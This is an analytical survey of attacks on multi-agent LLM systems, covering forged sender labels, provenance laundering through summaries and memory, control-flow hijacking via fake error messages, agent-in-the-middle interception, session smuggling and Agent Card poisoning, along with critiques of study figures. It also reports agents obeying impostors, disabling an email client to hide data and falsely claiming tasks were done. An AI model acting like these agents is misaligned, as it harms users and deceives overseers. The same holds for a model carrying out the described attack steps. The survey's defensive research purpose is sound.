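| System | The developer's standing instructions | An orchestrator creates a sub-agent and writes its instructions |
| User | Requests | An orchestrator sends a contractor its task, or a group chat passes on what other members wrote |
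| Assistant | The model's own replies | One agent hands over a whole conversation, and its replies look like the next agent's own |
| Tool | Results from tools | An orchestrator calls a contractor as if it were a tool and gets a report back |

Two agents can therefore have unequal influence over each other. When the planner in the travel system sends the booker an order, it typically arrives in the booker's user slot, and the booker's training favours obeying it. The booker's reply reaches the planner as tool output, which the planner's training favours treating as information. The booker's obedience is reasonable, because a booker that questioned every order would be useless.

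Text can gain authority as it passes between agents. A line from a hotel's web page reaches the relay as tool output, which ranks lowest. If the planner copies that line into an order, the booker receives it as a user message, and the booker's training to rank messages by source no longer leads it to discount the line.

The booking agent also lacks the context that might show the line shouldn't be trusted. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar failure, with no attacker involved, in a catalogue of threats that they compiled with generative AI and had an expert review. One agent takes the wrong user number from a conversation, and the next agent, which never received the conversation, looks up the wrong person's accounts.

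### Names that anyone can type

In a group chat, the owner's messages and a stranger's may both arrive in the user slot, so the model has to tell them apart by name. Many frameworks write the sender's name in front of each message, and the model receives the name and the message as one piece of text. If a guest review contains a line that begins with the approver's name and says that a payment has cleared, the model has to determine whether the software or the guest wrote that name.

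The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), a classification of attacks on AI systems, lists false identity claims in prompts and forged metadata among the ways to get past access controls. In one of its scenarios, an attacker changes an agent's metadata to claim an administrator's identity and gains access to restricted tools. In another, the attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool but with a higher priority. An agent that requests the database tool by name then gets the malicious one, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade it of anything.

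In Google's A2A protocol, agents from different organisations find one another through Agent Cards, small files that describe who an agent is and what it can do. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) reports that A2A doesn't require end-to-end signing of these cards, so an attacker can forge or alter one. The paper gives the example of a false hotel agent that redirects a travel planner's payments to a fraudulent address. ACP, a rival protocol, makes signing the equivalent file optional.

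An attacker can also forge the origin of a message inside a genuine tool's output. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with coding agents that read discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. An outsider posts a comment containing text that imitates the label identifying a comment's author, and the agent mistakes the attacker's command for a fix from the project's maintainer. Instructing the agent to trust only maintainers makes this worse, because the agent then acts on the label that the attacker forged. All three agents in the demonstration asked for the user's approval before running a command, but they cited the maintainer's supposed fix as the reason, which makes approval likely.

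*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that cryptographically signing an agent's description of itself makes the agent much harder to impersonate, but doesn't stop an attacker from signing a false statement of intent with their own key. The paper compares this with email, where authentication standards made senders' identities verifiable and reduced some kinds of abuse, but spam and phishing continued.

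The software that receives a message also has to check its signature, because a language model can't reliably verify one by reading it, and anyone can type "signature valid" as easily as a name. If the check fails, the software needs to discard the message, limit what the agent may do with it, or put it in a lower-ranked slot. If the software only adds a note to the context window, the model still has to weigh one piece of text against another.

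### The owner's name in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when agents with real tools had to work out who was speaking. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, lasting memory and a computer's command line. Four of the six agents on the study's chat servers used Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and communicated by email and on Discord, a chat service where people and agents shared channels. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents normally and tried to break them.

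The study distinguishes an agent's *owner*, who configures it, controls the machine it runs on and can change its permissions, from a *non-owner*, anyone else who interacts with it. Shapira and colleagues stress that a displayed identity is not the same as verified authority. The agents had unrestricted tool use and full command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights, so anyone an agent obeyed could reach most of what was on its machine.

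Some agents followed instructions from non-owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. In a dispute over keeping information confidential, one agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its whole email client instead, without reliably verifying that the information was gone. Other agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise. An orchestrator therefore has reason not to believe a contractor's report even when nobody has tampered with it.

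Discord users can change their display names whenever they like, and in the impersonation case a non-owner took the owner's name. The agent noticed the deception in the channel where they had already been talking, but accepted the false owner in a new private channel. This is probably because the first channel's history gave the agent something to compare the name with, while in the new channel it had little more than the name. Discord also gives every account an identifier that stays the same when the display name changes. A few lines of ordinary code could compare it with the owner's identifier in every channel, regardless of what conversation history the model has.

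OpenClaw's memory could make such a mistake last. On every turn, the program adds files to the model's context, including the agent's operating instructions and a profile of its user, and the agent can edit all of them. An impostor whom the agent obeys once could try to get the agent to write a false claim about its owner into those files. The model would then read that claim as part of the agent's configuration on every later turn, even after the conversation with the impostor had ended.

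These case studies show that something can happen, but not how often. The participants chose their own attacks, and the paper documents eleven cases in detail without giving success rates. It also records failed attacks, in which agents refused to help with email spoofing, rejected an attempt at social engineering and, in one case, coordinated with each other over a suspicious request. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions, and OpenClaw's scheduling features often didn't work, so the agents had less opportunity to cause trouble by themselves than the set-up suggests.

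### Eighteen models and a request from a peer

The most cited experiment on attack success rates is in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave agents access to a command line and tried to make them install malware that would let an attacker control the machine remotely. They tested eighteen models: four from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, two Claude 4 models, three Gemini models, four from Mistral, two Llama models, two Qwen3 models and a variant of DeepSeek-R1.

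The malicious command reached the agent in three ways. In the direct attack, it was in the user's prompt. In the document attack, it was in invisible text in a document the agent retrieved to answer an innocent question. In the peer attack, one agent retrieved the poisoned document and passed the command to another agent with command-line access. The system message in each condition included an instruction to work "efficiently and securely".

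Lupinacci and colleagues prepared six malicious prompts by combining three forms of the command with two messages urging the agent to run it. They ran each prompt up to three times and counted a model as vulnerable if any of the six succeeded. By this measure, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) were vulnerable to the direct attack, 15 (83.3%) to the document attack and all 18 to the peer attack. In the direct attack, five models identified the command as malicious but still ran it.

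Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy and apply looser security rules to them than to humans. They suggest that safety training has focused on conversations between people and models and neglected those between agents.

An earlier version of the paper reported instead that 14 of 17 models (82%) obeyed a malicious peer, and some accounts still repeat that figure. Adding one more vulnerable model would make it only 15 of 18, or 83%. If the original 17 all remained in the sample, three that had resisted a peer in the earlier version must count as vulnerable in the later one. The rise to 100% therefore reflects a change in how some models were tested or scored, and doesn't show whether models have become more trusting over time.

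Counting a single success as a failure of the model also pushes the totals up. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Running six prompts three times each gives 18 attempts. If a single success counts a model as vulnerable, a model that refused nine times out of ten would still have an 85% chance of being counted, assuming the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, but repeating them still raises the chance. This way of counting is reasonable if an attacker can keep trying, but it hides the difference between a model that complies occasionally and one that always does.

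In the paper's prompt-by-prompt results, the direct attack succeeded in about 74% of the 108 combinations of model and prompt, the document attack in 58% and the peer attack in 81%. By this measure, a request from a peer was only slightly more dangerous than one from a user. Success rates also differed greatly between models.

| Model | Direct (of 6) | Document (of 6) | Peer (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
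| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 variant | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The models that best resisted a user gave way most when the command came through a peer agent. Llama 4 refused all six direct prompts but ran the command for four of the six in the peer attack. GPT-4o did equally badly in both tests, and the DeepSeek variant obeyed the peer less often than the user. With so few prompts, a difference of one or two may be chance. The increases for the Claude models and Llama 4 are larger and need an explanation, but peer trust may not be the reason for them.

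### What else changed when the peer asked

At least two things besides trust between agents changed between the conditions in Lupinacci and colleagues' study, so their design doesn't isolate trust as the only relevant difference, although they say it does.

One difference between the direct and peer attacks is the system message. In the direct attack, it told the model that user requests could contain text, explanations or commands. In the peer attack, it told the model that other agents would invoke it "to complete specific operations". A model that complied with its peer was therefore also following its developer's instructions, which rank highest in the context window.

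The wording changed too. In the direct attack, the command came with a message that demanded immediate execution without confirmation or told the model to ignore what it knew, both familiar signs of an attack. In the peer attack, the calling agent passed on only the command, so an invoked agent that had learned to detect manipulative language would have had less to detect. This could explain much of the rise among the Claude models and Llama 4, which had flagged most of the direct prompts as malicious.

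Lupinacci and colleagues don't specify where the peer's message went in the invoked agent's context window. They used LangChain and LangGraph, and developers using these frameworks commonly put a calling agent's text in the user slot. If the peer's message went there, the invoked model may have obeyed it just as it would have obeyed any plainly worded request from a user.

A cleaner experiment would keep the wording, the tools and the system message fixed and change one thing at a time. Let P(slot, sender) be the share of malicious requests that a model carries out. Then

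effect of the sender = P(user slot, agent) − P(user slot, human)

effect of the slot = P(user slot, agent) − P(tool slot, agent)

If models trust other agents more than they trust people, the sender's effect should be clearly above zero. If they mainly obey whatever is in the user slot, the sender's effect should be close to zero and the slot's effect should be large. Lupinacci and colleagues measured neither effect, because their comparison with the direct attack changed the wording and system message along with the sender.

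Simple trust in peers does not easily explain one of Lupinacci and colleagues' follow-up tests. They replaced the command line with a tool that checks whether another computer responds, and hid the malicious command beside a legitimate address. All three models they chose as representative passed the hidden command to the tool in the direct and document attacks. None did so in the peer attack, because the invoked agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. When the agents were given a different restricted tool, one with an option to run other programs, the peer attack succeeded on all three. Lupinacci and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent treats having a tool as permission to use it, which would mean that the result depended on the tool and not on the agent making the request.

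Whatever the cause, a developer who builds a system in the same way, with a similar system message and unrestricted tools, should expect the invoked agent to run the command. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If the slot is responsible, developers can put text from other agents in a lower-ranked slot. If models trust other agents more than people, model developers need to train them on conversations between agents. If models comply because the request shows no signs of manipulation, neither change would help much, because a plain request would look just as harmless in another slot.

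All eighteen models were released in 2025 or earlier, and no published study appears to have repeated the comparison on models released in 2026. *Agents of Chaos* includes newer models but gives no rates. Mellafe Zuvic's test of 27 models did not involve requests from another agent.

*CoSec* (2026), a September benchmark for agents that work in shared communities, comes closer to testing whom an agent obeys. Its separate attacks include claiming that the owner has already approved something, posing as an owner, manager or emergency responder, and presenting an instruction as a quotation from an earlier conversation. Another attack plants a rule in the agent's memory that gives a certain role broad access to information. In one scenario, a colleague named Liam tells Maya's agent that she approved an old data source and asks it to fill in a shared table from that source. The agent has to keep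 a private financial detail out of the table and still finish a legitimate update for a third person, so it can't pass by refusing everyone. *CoSec* runs each agent product with its own planning, memory and tools, so the same model can score differently depending on the software around it.

### Setting trust by hand

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a number that the experimenter sets, and measures how much information leaks at each setting. One agent, the custodian, holds sensitive data. Another, the seeker, asks for help with a task that requires only part of the data or a summary of it. For instance, a project manager's agent that needs a budget has to know the team's total pay, but not each person's salary and home address.

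The trust coefficient τ (tau) represents how much the custodian trusts the seeker. Xu and colleagues set it at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They wrote 19 scenarios about office work, deep-sea archaeology and a Mars colony, and ran 1,488 chains of interaction between the two agents. They used four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and Llama-3-8B) and three frameworks for connecting agents (AgentScope, AutoGen and LangGraph).

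Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of chains in which the custodian's output goes beyond the minimum that the task needs:

OER(τ) = chains with excess information ÷ all chains at that τ

The second measure, authorisation drift, describes how much this rate varies with τ. It is the weighted variance

AD = Σ w(τ) × (OER(τ) − mean OER)²

where the weights w(τ) add up to one. Xu and colleagues often describe AD as a slope, but a variance has no direction. With DeepSeek on AutoGen, one of the office scenarios had an over-exposure rate of 80% at low trust and 40% at both higher settings. Its drift was 0.036, even though more trust went with less leakage.

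The overall rates were as follows.

| Model and framework | OER at τ = 0.1 | OER at τ = 0.5 | OER at τ = 0.9 | Reported AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% | 0.007 |

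The drift reported for LangGraph doesn't match its over-exposure rates. With equal weights, those rates give a variance of about 0.009, and no choice of weights could raise it above 0.011. The other five drift values agree with the formula. LangGraph therefore seems to be less sensitive to τ than AgentScope, contrary to the paper's ranking.

Leakage rose with τ in every row. Xu and colleagues call this the trust-vulnerability paradox, because the trust that helps agents cooperate also exposes more information. But τ acts through two functions that they defined in advance. One sets how strictly the custodian refuses, verifies and summarises. The other sets how much detail it includes, such as whether it adds records about individuals. Raising τ therefore amounts to telling the custodian to check less and disclose more. The increase in leakage shows that the models followed their settings,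 not that agents grow careless as they come to trust one another.

To test whether a model infers trust for itself, an experimenter would keep the custodian's rules the same and change what it knows about the seeker. One custodian might have ten honest exchanges with the seeker in its history, and another might have none. If the first released more in response to the same request, the difference would come from trust the model had inferred from that history.

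Even at the lowest trust setting (τ = 0.1), where the custodian was supposed to release only the minimum, every system leaked in some chains. Moving DeepSeek from the AgentScope framework to AutoGen at that setting raised over-exposure from 12% to 38%, almost as much as raising τ from 0.1 to 0.5 within AgentScope. A company that tests an agent in one framework therefore can't assume that the result will hold in another. Results for individual scenarios are less reliable than the overall rates, because 1,488 chains amount to only about four for each combination of scenario, trust level and system.

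Xu and colleagues also claim that higher trust improves task success, which is the other half of the paradox. But the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B, about 5%, 22% and 71%, are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the graph they cite in support plots over-exposure. They may have measured success separately and misreported it. As published, the paper gives good evidence that leakage rises with τ, but little evidence that task success does.

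Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the leakage, both on AgentScope. Splitting the sensitive data among several custodians lowered over-exposure at τ = 0.9 from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama-3-8B. Adding a guardian agent to supervise the custodian reduced the rates to 40% and 36%, respectively. At the lowest trust setting, however, splitting the data raised DeepSeek's rate from 12% to 21%. The researchers attribute this increase to the extra messages between custodians, which count as slight exposure under their strict scoring.

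Over-exposure also varied with the kind of request, averaging 20% when an instruction was openly malicious, such as an attempt at impersonation, and 41% when the seeker made an urgent request or one outside the normal scope of the work. Xu and colleagues think the obvious signs of an attack made impersonation easier to detect. Checking the seeker's identity would do little to prevent over-exposure from urgent requests, because a genuine colleague can ask for too much.

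## How attackers use intermediaries between agents

By influencing an intermediary, an attacker can reach agents that never see the attacker's own words.

### What each operation removes

A router decides which agent receives a message. If it forwards the message under its own name, the recipient can't tell who originally sent it. A summariser removes the exact wording, including any phrasing that might have looked suspicious. A broker matches a request with an agent that offers to do the work, so the requesting agent may not know who did it. Several agents can read and write notes in shared memory, and a note can outlast the conversation that showed it came from a stranger's web page.

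*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) defines provenance loss as the removal of information about where stored text came from, who contributed to it or how an agent derived it. Laundering follows when the altered text appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants. Even if the facts are intact, a later agent can't tell whether a claim is web content, a user's preference, another model's guess or company policy.

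When a long conversation fills a coding agent's context window, the agent's software has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested nine open-source coding agents. Before summarising, five of them convert the conversation to plain text, with a typed label showing whether each message came from the user or a tool. The other four keep the sender's role in a separate field that text cannot alter. Dabirsiaghi planted a line in a tool's output that imitated the user's label and gave standing approval for a command. Across three models, the five agents that rely on typed labels recorded the approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of trials, while the other four never did.

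The summarising model was following its instructions when it copied what looked like a user's instruction into the section for user instructions. In one flattening agent, the same words passed as the user's in 87% of trials with the forged label, but in only 6% without it.

Dabirsiaghi then gave the summaries to a fresh agent with command-line access, running a GPT-5.6 model. The agent ran the attacker's command in all five trials after a short history, and in two of five after a history of about 263,000 tokens. A genuine approval from the user produced the same results at both lengths, so the drop shows that the agent was more cautious about the command in general, not that it detected the forgery. Dabirsiaghi ran few trials, and he works for Pixee, a security company. He studied an agent's own history, not messages between agents, but a relay that flattens a conversation before summarising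 it for another agent would destroy the same information.

Laundering may cause no immediate harm. In one test with a small model, *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that rewriting outside content for storage gave it higher authority in 99.0% of cases, but the attack reached its goal immediately in only 8.3%. A developer who measured only immediate success would think the memory was fairly safe.

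### A hotel price behind a card check

Suppose the attacker who edits the Lisbon hotel's page now replaces the price with an error message. In it, the attacker claims that rates are available only after a refundable €60 card check, payable to an account named on the page. The relay reports that the price lookup failed because the hotel requires a card check. The planner still needs a price, so it orders the payment, which is within budget and goes through.

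| Recipient | What it can verify | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | The page came from the hotel's web address, and its exact wording | Who edited the page, and whether the card check is real |
| Planner | The relay sent the report, if the relay signs its messages | Which words came from the hotel, and whether the error is a real fault |
| Booker | The planner sent the order, if the planner signs it | That text on a web page prompted the order |
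| Approver | The amount, the payee and the remaining budget | Why the trip needs this payment |
| Payment service | The card credential is valid and within its limit | Anything about the trip |

Each recipient can check its immediate sender, and every signature in the chain is genuine. But the approver, which can stop the payment, has received none of the evidence against it, because only the relay read the hotel's page, and the relay cannot control the payment.

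To preserve that evidence, ordinary software could attach a source label to the hotel's text and carry it through every later message. Let L(x) be the level of trust that a system assigns to a piece of text. The safe rule for anything an agent writes is

L(output) = the lowest L among the inputs that influenced it

A careless system instead gives the output the relaying agent's trust level, so it trusts hotel text as much as it trusts the relay. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared the two rules for false information that reached an agent's memory through a trusted tool. The attack always succeeded when the information inherited the tool's trust level and always failed when it kept the level of its origin. The researchers did not build the software that would track origins, so the second result assumes that every origin is labeled correctly.

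Capping trust this way also blocks honest corrections. In the same study, accuracy on contradictory evidence fell from 100% to an average of 54% when information from a reliable source came through a low-trust channel. The travel planner would face a similar problem, because nearly everything it needs to know comes from websites it has no reason to trust.

### Hijacking the control flow

A system's control flow is the order in which it calls its agents. In the hotel example, the attacker hijacked the control flow by causing the planner to call the booker, which the attacker never addressed. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that control-flow hijacking could give an attacker control of a user's computer.

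They distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide what to do next. The attack puts hostile content where the orchestrator expects metadata:

1. A user asks the system to show the contents of a file, and the orchestrator passes the job to an agent that reads files.
2. The file contains a false error saying that nobody can view it without running it as a program.
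3. The file agent reports the error to the orchestrator as the outcome of its task.
4. The orchestrator looks for a way around the problem and calls a more powerful agent, one that executes code.
5. That agent runs the file, which connects the user's machine to the attacker's.

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In AutoGen, they tried three ways of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One uses an orchestrator that keeps a record of the task, Selector uses an orchestrator that keeps no such record, and round robin calls the agents in a fixed order. In the main experiment, a web page led the system to download the hostile file. The next table shows attack success rates, each based on 60 runs.

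| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper's headline averages range from 45% to 64%. The averages for AutoGen and MetaGPT are lower than the simple means of these rows, so the figures for individual models are safer to cite.

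The researchers compared these rates with two simpler attacks on the same systems. Older forms of indirect prompt injection worked in 0% to 1% of runs wherever the researchers measured them. Direct requests from the user to open the malicious connection worked in 0% to 50% of runs across systems, and 61 of the 67 successes involved Gemini models. GPT-4o never complied with a direct request, but systems running on it executed the same kind of code in 58% to 90% of the hijacking runs.

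A model's refusals were a poor indicator of whether a system built from it was safe. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce the code. The file agent then wrote its own version with a comment warning against executing it, and the execution agent ran it.

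Triedman and colleagues present hijacking as distinct from prompt injection, while the security company Trail of Bits treats it as a variant. Both attacks plant text in content that an agent reads, and the prompt injections used as a baseline came from older templates that gave overt commands. The comparison therefore shows that a plausible error succeeds where an overt command fails. To learn how much splitting the work among several agents contributes to the attack's success, a researcher would have to show the same false error to a single agent that can both read and execute files.

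Some other attacks seem to succeed less often against several agents than against one. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) reports that two attacks that succeeded 37% to 77% of the time on single agents never worked on Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. The single agents ran on a different platform, so the multi-agent structure may not explain the whole difference. Still, a system that resists attacks designed for one agent may be vulnerable to an attack written for an orchestrator.

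These results describe models from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on models from 2026. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, but it used older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Messages that imitated system formatting succeeded in 34% of attempts, and attempts to make the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent succeeded in 32%. Each figure is the highest rate among the three models, so a typical model would resist more of these attacks.

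Paul and Nandy report that cryptographic signatures, combined with a record of each message's origins, cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They say this is because injected instructions cannot forge a signature. But the relay's signature in the hotel example is genuine, so the record of origins would have to provide much of the protection. The experiment doesn't measure the effects of the two separately.

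### The design errors behind the attack

Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* presents working demonstrations built with Google's agent development toolkit. It reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that an attack is possible, but each isolates a design error.

In the simplest demonstration, a web-reading agent visits a hostile page and delegates to a more powerful agent that can run code. The more powerful agent accepts the request without checking where it originated, even though the web-reading agent is the one most exposed to strangers. Another demonstration gives the web-reading agent a malicious tool whose name suggests it makes search results safe. The agent uses the tool automatically, and the tool adds hostile instructions to the results.

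An attacker can use an agent's memory to plant an instruction that takes effect in a later request. The web-reading agent can store user preferences, and a malicious page gets it to save a preference for sending any code it finds straight to the execution agent. When the user later asks about a different page that contains code, the agent follows the stored preference. A check of the second request alone would find only an ordinary question about a web page. The error is letting outside text enter memory as a free-form preference. Where no human reviews such memory, Trail of Bits recommends restricting it to predefined values, such as Fahrenheit or Celsius for a weather service.

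An attack can still leak private data when the code is isolated from the user's computer. In another demonstration, the web-reading agent loads private medical records and then visits a page containing an incomplete program. The agent fills the gap with the records and passes the program to the execution agent, which runs it and sends the data out. Neither agent has to escape its container, because the attack uses permissions the developers granted.

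Cycles between agents add to the danger. If the execution agent can publish a web page that the web-reading agent can visit, the output of one attack can become the input of the next. Trail of Bits uses such a loop to plant a lasting preference, and self-spreading messages work the same way in larger groups of agents.

Developers may also check only one of the routes by which text enters a system. One demonstration system inspects text from the web for attacks, on the assumption that malicious content always arrives that way. An attacker hides an instruction in the web address itself, and because the user pastes the address into the request, the check never examines it. In the travel system, a check at the relay would have the same weakness if the employee pasted in a hotel's link. Trail of Bits argues that ordinary software should instead validate the whole sequence of calls, which is a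 form of control-flow restriction.

### Intercepting messages

An attacker may be able to alter messages in transit between agents without influencing what any agent reads from the web. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, call this an agent-in-the-middle attack. Their attacker uses a language model to read everything sent to one victim agent and write instructions for it. After each exchange, the model evaluates its progress and revises the instructions. The attacker knows the system's task but not its structure, and cannot alter any agent or any other communication link.

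The experiment compared four communication structures. In the *chain*, three agents pass messages in one direction and the last gives the answer. The *tree* has two parent agents with two children each. The children discuss the problem and report to their parents, who decide. In the *complete* structure, three agents can all talk to one another, and a separate model derives the answer from the whole discussion. The *random* structure connects four agents differently for each task.

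All agents normally used GPT-4o. One attack aimed to change the answer to a multiple-choice question or to insert a function that scans the user's file names into a program. Another aimed to make the system refuse to help. He and colleagues report these success rates on AutoGen:

| Task and attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, changed answer | 93% | 41% | 44% | 52% |
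| Physics questions, changed answer | 88% | 45% | 51% | 41% |
| Programming, hidden function | 95% | 90% | 96% | 83% |
| Biology questions, refusal | 96% | 94% | 95% | 89% |
| Programming, refusal | 87% | 84% | 87% | 85% |

He and colleagues conclude that chains are the most vulnerable and that discussion lets honest agents challenge a false message. The figures for changed answers support this, but the other attacks worked almost equally well in the chain, tree and complete structures. Adding an extra function to a correct program doesn't contradict it, so the other agents have less reason to object.

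The victim's position explains part of the difference. In the complete structure, intercepting the second speaker changed 44% of the biology answers, while intercepting the third changed 95%, slightly more than in the chain. In the tree, moving the attack from a child to a parent raised the attack's success rate from 41% to 67%. In any structure, honest agents have less chance to correct the error when the attacker is close to the final decision.

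Tests on existing software-development systems show a similar pattern. MetaGPT uses a chain, and interception succeeded against it in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the victim and the task. In ChatDev, interception never worked through the agents playing chief executive and product chief, but it worked in 45% to 69% of cases through the technology chief and the programmer, who take part in the coding. ChatDev also states the goal and expected output of each phase, which He and colleagues think limits what an altered message can achieve.

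The changed answers would have been easy to catch. The attack shifted the correct letter four places, so A became E, but the questions offer only options A to D. A line of code that rejected any other letter would have blocked the attack. An answer switched from A to B would pass that check, and the experiment didn't measure how often such a switch would work.

He and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of structure because they also varied the number of agents and how the system reached its answer. *MESA* (2026) uses a better method for comparing links. It runs a task normally, then repeats it with false information on one link at a time, keeping the model, task and structure fixed.

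Routing can also determine whether an attack starts. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies attacks that combine a trigger in one segment of a request with a hidden template at a compromised agent. The attack can succeed only if the triggering segment reaches that agent. In a chain or a branching network, each routing decision changes the chance that it does.

Ordinary encryption and signatures would stop an outsider from altering messages on a link, but *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) notes that exchanges between agents often lack rigorous checks of this kind. Signatures on each link don't help if the attacker controls a router that opens messages and signs them again. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) therefore sends the same message by several routes and accepts it only if a strict majority deliver identical copies. This reduced successful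 tampering to zero as long as most routes were uncompromised. With five routes, an attacker would have to control three, unless all five pass through the same gateway, in which case controlling the gateway would be enough. Sending copies would not help in the hotel example, because the report was already misleading when the relay sent it.

### Instructions in the middle of a session

When an agent delegates a task to a remote agent, the two may exchange many messages before the final result. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a malicious remote agent can exploit that exchange, and called the technique agent session smuggling. The demonstration used the A2A protocol, which lets agents remember earlier messages in a session.

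The attack targeted a financial assistant with access to a user's investment portfolio. The user asked for news about the AI market, and the assistant delegated the request to a remote research assistant that the attackers controlled. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asked clarifying questions that looked harmless. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its conversation with the user, its developer's instructions and the details of its tools.

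In a second demonstration, the research assistant claimed that processing the news request required extra steps. The financial assistant then used its share-buying tool to buy ten shares that the user had never ordered. This version assumes that the attacker already knows which tools the victim has, which the first attack could reveal. In both cases the user received the expected news, and a typical chat window would have hidden everything that happened between the request and the reply.

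The assistant's log lists the exchange as a series of function calls and responses, so the remote agent's text seems to have arrived as tool output. Tool output's low rank as a source of instructions evidently didn't protect the assistant. Checking the remote agent's identity wouldn't have helped much either, because the messages came from the agent the assistant had hired.

Unit 42 doesn't consider this a flaw in A2A and expects the same problem in any protocol that supports continuing conversations. It published no success rates and had not seen the attack outside its own tests. The risk is lower where one administrator controls every agent and greatest between organisations, where an outside contractor can adapt its questions to each answer.

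### Agents that make themselves intermediaries

A malicious agent can also try to become the intermediary. In A2A, a broker may choose contractors by their Agent Cards. LevelBlue's *Agent in the middle* presents a small proof of concept in which an agent uses its card to win a broker's tasks. It can then copy the users' data or return false results. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a related attack, in which the card contains instructions that the broker's model follows while planning, so the card can do harm before its owner receives any tasks.

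The broadest test on current models is *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, October 2026), which covered six models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Kimi-K3 and Gemini-3.6-Flash, in a system with a supervisor and nine specialised agents. During one legitimate task, a malicious agent tried to persuade the supervisor to involve it in later tasks outside its role. For example, a payment agent might try to get involved in handling a personal message. An attack counted as successful if the agent then took part in such a task or influenced who received it.

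When the same model ran every agent and the malicious agent worked alone, the attack's success rate ranged from 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 85% for GPT-5.6-Sol. In nearly all of these cases, the supervisor gave the whole task to the malicious agent, which passed it to the right specialist and reported the result back. This let the malicious agent read both the request and the answer.

Forged records made some supervisors much easier to deceive. Against Gemini-3.6-Flash, the malicious agent succeeded in 16% of tasks when it merely claimed a wider role, and in 99% when it invented a history of such tasks passing through it. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 1% to 53%. But GPT-5.6-Sol accepted the bare claim and the forged history at similar rates (83% and 85%), and GLM-5.3 accepted the bare claim more often than the forgery. Some supervisors apparently did not require evidence, while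 those that did would accept a record written by the agent it favoured.

Zhang and colleagues measured unwanted participation rather than theft or damage. An agent might seek extra work only to promote its owner's services. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, the system still completed 94% of its tasks under the forged-history attack, so a user who judged it by its results would have had little reason to investigate.

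## How gatekeeper agents decide, and how they are deceived

A false message can pass through a chain of agents and do no harm if a gatekeeper blocks the action at the end. In the hotel example, the approver could have stopped the payment, but it checked only the amount and approved it. A different check might have caught the fraud, although an attacker can get around any single kind of check.

### Three kinds of gate

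A gate can decide based on who sends the request, what the request contains, or what is on record. The approver in the travel system is an identity gate if it passes any order that the planner has signed. It is a content gate if it blocks payments above €900 or has a language model look for signs of fraud, and a record gate if it requires an entry showing that the employee accepted the itinerary. Software projects often use record gates, for instance by accepting a change only after the tests have passed and a colleague has reviewed the code.

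An attacker can get past a gatekeeper that checks identity by stealing a credential or by tricking its rightful holder into misusing it, which is known as a confused deputy attack. A gatekeeper that judges the content of requests fails when a harmful request looks harmless. A gatekeeper that relies on a record fails when an attacker can write to the record or make the gatekeeper misread it.

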